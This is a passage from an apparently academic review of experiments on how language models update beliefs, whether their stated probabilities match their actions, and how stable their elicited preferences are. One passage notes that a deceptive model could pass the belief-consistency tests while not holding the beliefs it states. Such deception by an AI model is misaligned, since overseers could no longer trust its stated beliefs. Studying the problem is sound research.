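The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with three kinds of prompt. The questions covered forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope relating their change in belief to their current belief was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With a slope of 0.103, the average change per step is about 0.04 higher for a belief of 0.7 than for a belief of 0.3. Prompting the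 models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none.

A model can have a positive slope even if it follows Bayes' rule. The martingale property is about the average updated belief an agent expects under its own probabilities, while the regression uses the average that actually occurs. Suppose a cautious Bayesian gives a probability of 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. After an 80% accurate report on each claim, its beliefs will average about 0.76 and 0.24. The slope is 0.32, even though every update follows Bayes' rule. An overconfident Bayesian would have a negative slope.

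Cautious Bayesian updating seems unlikely to explain the slopes, at least for the forecasts. He and colleagues found that the combinations with slopes further from zero produced less accurate predictions, whereas a cautious Bayesian's predictions should become more accurate as it moves away from its starting point.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to data. They found the opposite error to He and colleagues, who mainly studied how models respond to their own reasoning. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched chemical and biological datasets for the best candidate, such as the most effective combination of ingredients for a reaction. In each round, a model chose a batch of candidates to test and saw the results. A separate model read its reasoning and estimated how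 likely the first model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. Across 1,350 searches, the slope was negative in every round, so the models were overreacting to the data.

Akke and colleagues had to correct for noise, because if a reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and even a Bayesian will seem to overreact. For example, if a fifth of the variance in the first readings is random error, the slope falls by 0.2. The slopes stayed negative after the correction. Such error would also have lowered the slopes He and colleagues measured, so it cannot explain why those were positive.

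A second measure supported the same conclusion. For a Bayesian, the average squared change in a belief z equals the average fall in z(1 − z), a measure of uncertainty. Both are 0.09 for the patient's original test in the earlier example. For the models, the average squared change was larger than the average fall in uncertainty. These results also appeared when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with arbitrary labels, such as makes of car and kinds of tree, which suggests that overconfidence about chemistry does not fully explain them.

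Predictable changes like these matter for identification because Eliaz and Spiegler's proof requires every source to leave the same average belief. Suppose a system at 0.7 expects its belief to average 0.72 if it thinks for longer and 0.66 if it fetches data. A term kz in its utility would then favour thinking by 0.06k, so the choice could reveal something about which belief the system prefers. But the system would have to foresee the changes, and neither He and colleagues nor Akke and colleagues asked the models to predict them.

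Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, came closer to testing what models expect. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, the probability of each possible value of some further detail about the patient, and the probability of the condition given each value. The conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave for each value, should average to its original answer. This version of the martingale test does not require accurate beliefs, so caution or overconfidence cannot distort it. The models' averages typically missed their original answers by much more than those of a statistical baseline trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best.

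### Calculating a posterior on request

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that more capable models update better when explicitly asked to, based on five families of models trained only to predict text.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a fictional world of proteins in which they set the prior and the rules linking each protein to its measurements. This let them calculate the correct posterior from the evidence a model had gathered. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues report that modern reasoning models calculated the posteriors exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When these models could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

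This is compatible with the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found. Real chemistry problems come without a stated prior or error rates, so a model has to supply its own. An agent deciding whether to open a log file usually has to do the same.

Some results that appear to show language models updating correctly are weak evidence that they do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one part of the work, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning the evidence was impossible under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives certainty from almost any prior, so a model could get the right answer while ignoring its prior.

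The order of evidence can also affect models when it should not. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. Order still mattered when the prompt told the models to update as Bayesians. A system that predicted this effect on its own judgment would have a good reason to refuse a weak additional report, even if it had no preference between verdicts.

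### Stated beliefs and actions

To interpret a system's choice of source, an observer needs to know its prior, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. In studies of people, asking for a probability can change the decision that follows, but a language model can give its probability and its decision in separate conversations, so neither affects the other.

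Experimenters often pay people for accurate answers and assume the people want more money. Yamin and colleagues thought any similar assumption about a model's utility would be hard to justify, so they looked for tests that didn't need one.

The first test checks whether a model's actions contain information that its stated beliefs leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease. If half of those it diagnoses as ill have the disease, but only a fifth of the others do, its diagnoses must contain information about these patients that its stated probability leaves out. The second test checks whether, as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its actions shift consistently towards those that are better if the patient is ill. The values of the actions are unknown, so a model passes if the pattern holds for at least one set of values.

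Yamin and colleagues tested four models or settings on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much, on average, adding the model's action to its stated belief reduced the error in predicting the true condition. It also shows the number of tasks in which the actions clearly followed the belief.

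| Model | Average fall in prediction error (95% interval) | Tasks in which actions clearly followed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

A more sensitive statistical test found that actions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was small on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The second test found only one clear violation, by Llama 4 Scout in diagnosing fevers, and the other six results were inconclusive. A stated probability therefore seems to be a fair but incomplete guide to what the stronger models act on.

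A model could pass both tests without holding the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues prove that passing means only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have behaved the same way, and they note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. The tests also can't detect a utility over beliefs. Once an agent's belief is fixed at z, a term u(z) adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent takes.

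### Which information models choose

An observer can also try to infer from a model's mistakes what it attends to. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) applies Caplin and Dean's method to language models. The observer uses a model's actions in at least two environments to look for utilities and attention costs that meet two conditions.

One condition is that the model could not do better by replacing every instance of one action with another. Suppose 60% of the texts that a model labels "mild" are severe. The model then cannot value all correct labels equally, because labeling all those texts "severe" would be correct more often. The other condition is that the model could not gain by using its attention strategy from one environment in another, after allowing for the attention each strategy requires.

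Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrate the method with a Llama model that graded texts for hate speech on a six-level scale. From 200 pairs of true and assigned levels, they estimated that the model valued correct grades most, especially for the most toxic texts. This is a toy example, with 200 observations spread over 36 possible pairs. Many utilities can meet the method's conditions, and they selected the one that did so by the widest margin. A model that simply found the worst texts easiest to recognise might have produced similar data. The Llama model was also never given a choice of sources, since the method infers attention instead of observing it.

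The searches that Akke and colleagues studied involve choosing information, because each test also gives the model information about untested candidates. Reasoning models favoured candidates with fairly predictable results more than any of the predictive statistical methods in the comparison did. An observer might conclude that the models disliked surprises.

Akke and colleagues instead attribute this to a lack of competence. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they intended to explore was only weakly related to how much they explored. Telling them explicitly to explore had no effect. They tended to choose candidates similar to those already in the prompt. When Akke and colleagues removed the past results and let the models learn from them only through a statistical tool, the models explored about as much as a standard statistical method.

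The tool recommended candidates, so it may have caused part of this change. A model's written intentions are also uncertain evidence of what guides its choices. Still, a stable dislike of surprises should not depend so heavily on whether past results are in the prompt.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that a medical agent that asks too few questions might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or might give weight to the burden on the patient. Knowing the agent's beliefs would help distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

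In all these tasks, the information could improve a later decision or answer. No experiment asked a model to choose between reports it could not use and then repeated the choice at other priors, so these experiments do not measure the curvature of a model's utility over beliefs.

### Forced choices and their stability

A more direct approach is to describe two outcomes to a model and require it to say which it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for a single utility function that fits a model's stated preferences across many scenarios. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

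Forced choices can cover comparisons that choices of source cannot. An experimenter can ask a model whether it would rather its last answer had been right or wrong, which compares two states and may reveal a state constant. To learn whether the model also wants to believe it was right, the experimenter could hold the state fixed, as with the writer's pill, and ask whether, if its answer was wrong, it would rather know that or believe it was right. However, the model only names an outcome and does not have to experience it.

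A language model's answers may differ from what it would do. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests to compare the two. In the work on Bayesian hypocrisy, for example, Claude always gave the lowest possible ratings for fairness and justice to a person who had made Bayesian judgements, though its own probabilities were close to Bayesian.

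Preferences may also change with the wording of the prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It concludes that the tests can help diagnose a trained system but are not evidence of a stable utility function.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the wording of a prompt affected the probabilities that models stated. In one version, they told the models that they would be scored by squared error. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did across repeated runs of the standard prompt, but those from Llama 4 Scout changed much more.

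A model could have different coherent preferences under different prompts, so coherence within one wording is not conclusive. A stricter test would estimate a utility function from the model's choices under one set of prompts and use it to predict its choices under another.

### Preference, habit or imitation

If a model consistently chose the vaguer of two free reports, however the experimenter worded the question, it might have a preference over the beliefs the reports could produce.

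The model might instead be following a trained habit, like the one that may have led the web agents described earlier to favour certain sites. In another possible case, Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose a certain group of amino acids too often when the protein's name was TrpB, even though those amino acids gave worse results on average.

The model might also be imitating people. Human writing contains many characters who would rather not know something, and a model trained on it may reproduce their choices when a prompt resembles their situation. The work on persuasion games shows that large models can take on such roles. When the prompt described a non-Bayesian updating rule, the models' beliefs moved in the direction and by about the amount the rule predicted.

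An experimenter could try to separate these explanations as follows:

| Change to the experiment | Preference over beliefs | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the sources' names | Choice follows the information | Choice follows the name, if that is the cue | Choice follows whatever the character would care about |
| Describe the chooser as an anxious patient, then as a calm statistician | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | Choice changes with the character |
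| Test a version from before the model's later training | No clear prediction | Choice disappears, if later training taught the habit | Choice may already be present |

These predictions are approximate. A habit of choosing whatever the prompt calls "less detailed" would persist if the names changed, and a model with preferences of its own might still play a character when asked. Training could also turn imitation into a lasting preference. If it rewarded a model for acting like a cautious person, the model might keep avoiding certain reports even when no prompt suggested such a character.
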